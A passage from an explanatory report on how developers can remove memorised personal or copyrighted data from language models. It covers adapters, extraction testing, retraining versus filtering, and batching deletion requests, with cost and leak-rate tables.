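If staff in different departments are allowed to see different records, the hospital should also reconsider training one model on all of them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that respecting such permissions may require separate models, or small add-ons called adapters, at greater cost. With an adapter for each department, the hospital could also delete a patient's letters by retraining only the adapters that were trained on them.

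The new model could output a correct diagnosis even if the remedy had worked. Bogen and colleagues describe how a model could infer someone's health status from details in the prompt and from what it has learned about similar people. Testers should compare patients from the letters with similar patients whose letters the hospital never used. If the model reveals diagnoses more accurately for the first group, the letters are still identifiable. Testers should run the same comparison on the base model, because the plan depends on that model being clean.

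### A whole book in an open-weight model

Suppose a publisher shows that anyone can extract most of a novel from a 70-billion-weight model that people can download freely.

The developer should close its download page at once and ask hosting sites to remove their copies. This slows the spread of the model but doesn't remove the copies people already have. If the developer also runs the model as a service, it can filter out passages from the book there. Other companies that run the model have to build their own filters, and the developer can help by giving them hashes of passages from the book.

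The developer should also ask whether the publisher will sell a licence, which could settle the dispute without any change to the model. If the publisher won't, the developer should train the next version on data without the book, either from scratch or from a checkpoint saved before the book first appeared in training. Continuing from the old weights would carry the memorised text into the new version. To remove the book from the data, the developer has to search for pirated copies, excerpts and long quotations in reviews as well.

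The safer decision is to keep the download closed until a retrained version is ready. Unlearning the book costs much less, but anyone who downloads the model would have the means to reverse it, and there is little evidence that such edits survive further training. Retraining is expensive for a single book, so a developer might prefer to reopen the download with an edited model that has passed severe tests. The developer should then describe the text as suppressed, not removed, and accept that it can't correct downloaded copies if somebody recovers the book.

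Testers should work on the weights without any filter, as the public would. They should sample repeatedly, reduce the weights to 4-bit precision, and fine-tune the model on public-domain novels. The remedy has failed if the model then produces passages of 50 tokens or more from the book much more often than from a comparable book that can't have been in its training data.

### When to wait for the next training run

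A developer can reasonably wait until the next scheduled training run to delete data if it has tested its temporary protection, nobody else has the weights, and the law doesn't require removal sooner. CNIL accepts filters until the next run when the developer can't retrain within the GDPR's deadlines. In California, a business has 45 days to answer a deletion request and can extend that to 90.

An extra training run saves only the difference between its own length and the wait for the next scheduled model. If a run takes 60 days and the next scheduled model will be ready in 90, an extra run started today would finish 30 days sooner. The table uses the two illustrative leak rates from the layered system.

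| Next model ready in | Days saved by an extra run | Leaks avoided at 0.5 a day | Leaks avoided at 2.5 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 | 15 | 75 |
| 300 days | 240 | 120 | 600 |

Improving the filter may help more than an extra retraining run. Raising its catch rate from 50% to 90% would prevent two more leaks a day, or 180 over 90 days, starting immediately. The case for an extra run is much stronger when the next model is 300 days away.

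Handling requests in batches reduces the cost of each one. A $13 million run costs $13,000 per request if it covers 1,000 of them, and $130 if it covers 100,000. If the developer was going to train a new model anyway, the requests add only the cost of cleaning and testing.

CNIL allows batching but doesn't prescribe a procedure. The evidence on cleaning and testing suggests these steps:

1. Record each request with its legal deadline and the temporary protection in place.
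2. Delete the data from the training set straight away, so that nobody uses it to train another model in the meantime.
3. Search for near-duplicates, and mask the whole class of data if the model doesn't need it.
4. Close the batch on a fixed date before training. Keep later requests behind the filter until the next run.
5. Test the new model for every item in the batch before taking any of them off the filter.
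6. Tell each person which version no longer includes their data, and ask users to delete older versions.

Deleting data from the training set also removes the developer's easiest way to test whether a model has memorised it, so the developer may need to keep a small, secure test file until the new model passes. The developer should also set a date for deleting that file.

Some events should make the developer reconsider waiting:

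- Testers or users get past the temporary protection, and the developer can't quickly repair it.
- Somebody steals the weights, or the developer decides to publish them.
- An investigation finds that the data is more sensitive, or the leak more widespread, than it first appeared.
- A regulator or court sets a deadline for removal that the next scheduled run would miss.
- The next run slips.
- Removal becomes much cheaper. CNIL warns that developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today if unlearning and related techniques improve.

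None of these always justifies a full extra run. If a thief already has the weights, retraining doesn't remove the data from the stolen copy, though it prevents a second theft from exposing the same data. A two-week delay may matter little if the filter works well. The developer should recalculate the leaks avoided using the new dates and leak rate, and weight the result by the harm each leak could do.

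A temporary filter can become permanent if nobody has to review it. NIST suggests considering how long each containment measure should last, with examples ranging from an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours to a permanent solution. A developer can apply this to memorised data by giving every temporary filter entry an expiry date shortly after the next model is due. If the model is late, a named person should decide whether to extend the entry or start an earlier training run, and the filter should stay active until then.
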